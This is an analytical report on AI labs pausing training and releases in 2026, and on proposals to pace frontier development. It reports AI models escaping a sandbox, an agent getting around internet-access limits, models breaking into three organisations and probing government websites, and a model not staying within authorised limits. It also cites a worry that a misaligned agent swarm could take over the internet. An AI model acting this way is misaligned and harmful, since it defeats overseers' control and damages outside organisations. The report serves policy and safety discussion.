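In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company also slowed the release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment.

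OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. That month Reuters also reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Anthropic's largest delay was the one Amodei announced on 30 November. It affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. It applies to one model, although Dima described it as an extra step for every new model.

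| Company and month | What it stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reward-based training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | A model escaped its sandbox | Two weeks for the training of its latest models; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks |
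| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access during training | No end date announced at the time |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | Indefinite |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | To improve security, alignment and detection of misuse | At least six weeks for pretraining; no fixed date for releases |

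The Associated Press connected OpenAI's September pause in training with earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

The pause had apparently ended, at least in part, by late November. On the 26th, thezvi's *AI #196* mentioned that OpenAI had released two models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. OpenAI might have done much of the models' training before the pause, so their release doesn't show exactly when training resumed. But it would be hard to sell an advanced model while banning it from using tools.

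Four of the five interruptions followed something going wrong, in a test or outside the company. They show that developers will stop after a visible failure, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop because a model might be hiding a problem. Safety may not have been the only motive, since a company whose AI breaks into other people's computers also has to worry about lawsuits.

### What stopping cost, and whether rivals waited

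Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and Astra 6.2 was available by 26 November, so the pause seems to have delayed a new Astra by at most about eight weeks. The August pause probably did less competitive harm, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and other models had used most of the computing power that Astra's restrictions freed.

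Google doesn't seem to have waited while OpenAI paused. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes other outlets' articles. Google must have started work on at least some of these models before the pause, so the releases don't prove that it took advantage of it. A better test would be whether Google changed its training plans after OpenAI stopped, but outsiders can't see those plans.

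Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is nearly as long as the median time a model stays at the top, and about a fifth of Chinese models' seven-month lag.

Anthropic should lose less than six weeks of progress, because it is continuing its smaller research projects. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses, and it trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

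Much of this work would help Anthropic in a race anyway, because a competitor that stole its model would catch up immediately. Anthropic could also afford a delay more easily than most companies, having raised $81.3 billion from investors eleven days before Amodei's announcement. But it did move people away from capabilities, a bigger shift than OpenAI made after promising computing power to its alignment team in 2023. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

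### How much time a waiting period gains

Anthropic has also limited its own recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety research straight away. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend the wait.

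Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

He supposes that AI will go through six more generations of Claude before it reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. But even this overstates the delay, because people and older models will continue the research in the meantime. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as it is with the old one, a wait of *d* days costs:

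*d × (1 − 1 ÷ k) days of progress*

If each new model made research 50% faster, a 14-day wait would set research back by less than five days, and six such waits would set it back by four weeks. With the same speedup, Amodei's proposed law would set research back by 20 to 30 days each time, or four to six months over six generations. That is much less than the extra year or two he hopes for, unless the agency often extended the wait or each new model made research several times faster.

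The two-week wait also lets Anthropic's safety researchers use the best model while its capabilities researchers use an older one. It gives the safety researchers time to notice a fault before the model helps build its successor. Two weeks may be too short for that, since OpenAI took up to 55 days to find out about the Medicare incident.

In September, Amodei also worried that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, a delay of a few weeks at one company won't much change when that becomes possible.

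### Whether one company's caution spreads

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the race by arguing that the company can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

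Some evidence supports his view. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI quickly made the same promise. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that such access lets evaluators learn things the public can't.

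But the companies have been slower to deliver all of this access. They are letting evaluators in but want to protect their trade secrets, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He doesn't think better practices justify the race if even the best ones are still inadequate.

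The practices that have spread so far put a company at much less of a disadvantage than pausing would. A rival can copy a safety policy or give some evaluators access without falling behind. No other leading company is known to have copied Anthropic's six-week delay, though Amodei announced it only recently.

### Calls to slow down together

Amodei's September essay took up the theme of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July call for joint action. He thinks proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could make good use of more time. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late.

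He proposed that companies let evaluators in, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

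The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said this had been a major topic at OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

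Musk's version would reduce misuse but add little time for alignment research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The company would also learn less about the unreleased model's faults if the public never used it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model by itself, but it doesn't refute Amodei's argument that a company acting alone can't wait for long.

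Altman and Brockman wrote about the subject again on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that OpenAI had been making safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals were using.

OpenAI has suggested one way to reduce this uncertainty. It published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. If every company published current figures, each could see whether the others had slowed down. But a company that saw a rival catching up might hurry. The figures also might not reflect gains from later stages of training.

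### How governments have responded

In September, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, CBS News reported that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It might make careless development less likely, but a company could comply while training new models as quickly as before.

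Amodei wants Congress to go further. In his second essay, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period, and set broader limits on the pace of progress. Under his plan, a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the regulators. He also expects that large companies with many lawyers would help write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. This is a good reason to limit the regulator's powers and exempt small developers, but a less convincing reason to have no law, since the large companies already make these decisions without one.

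Amodei still opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, thinks it would bring great benefits, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. TheZvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out he was wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

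Alberto reports that China called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude it from global decisions. Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. But these restrictions make it harder to persuade the Chinese government that he wants both countries to be safer.

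The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology. The channel could help each country find out about the other's accidents sooner. The announcement didn't limit how quickly either country could develop AI.
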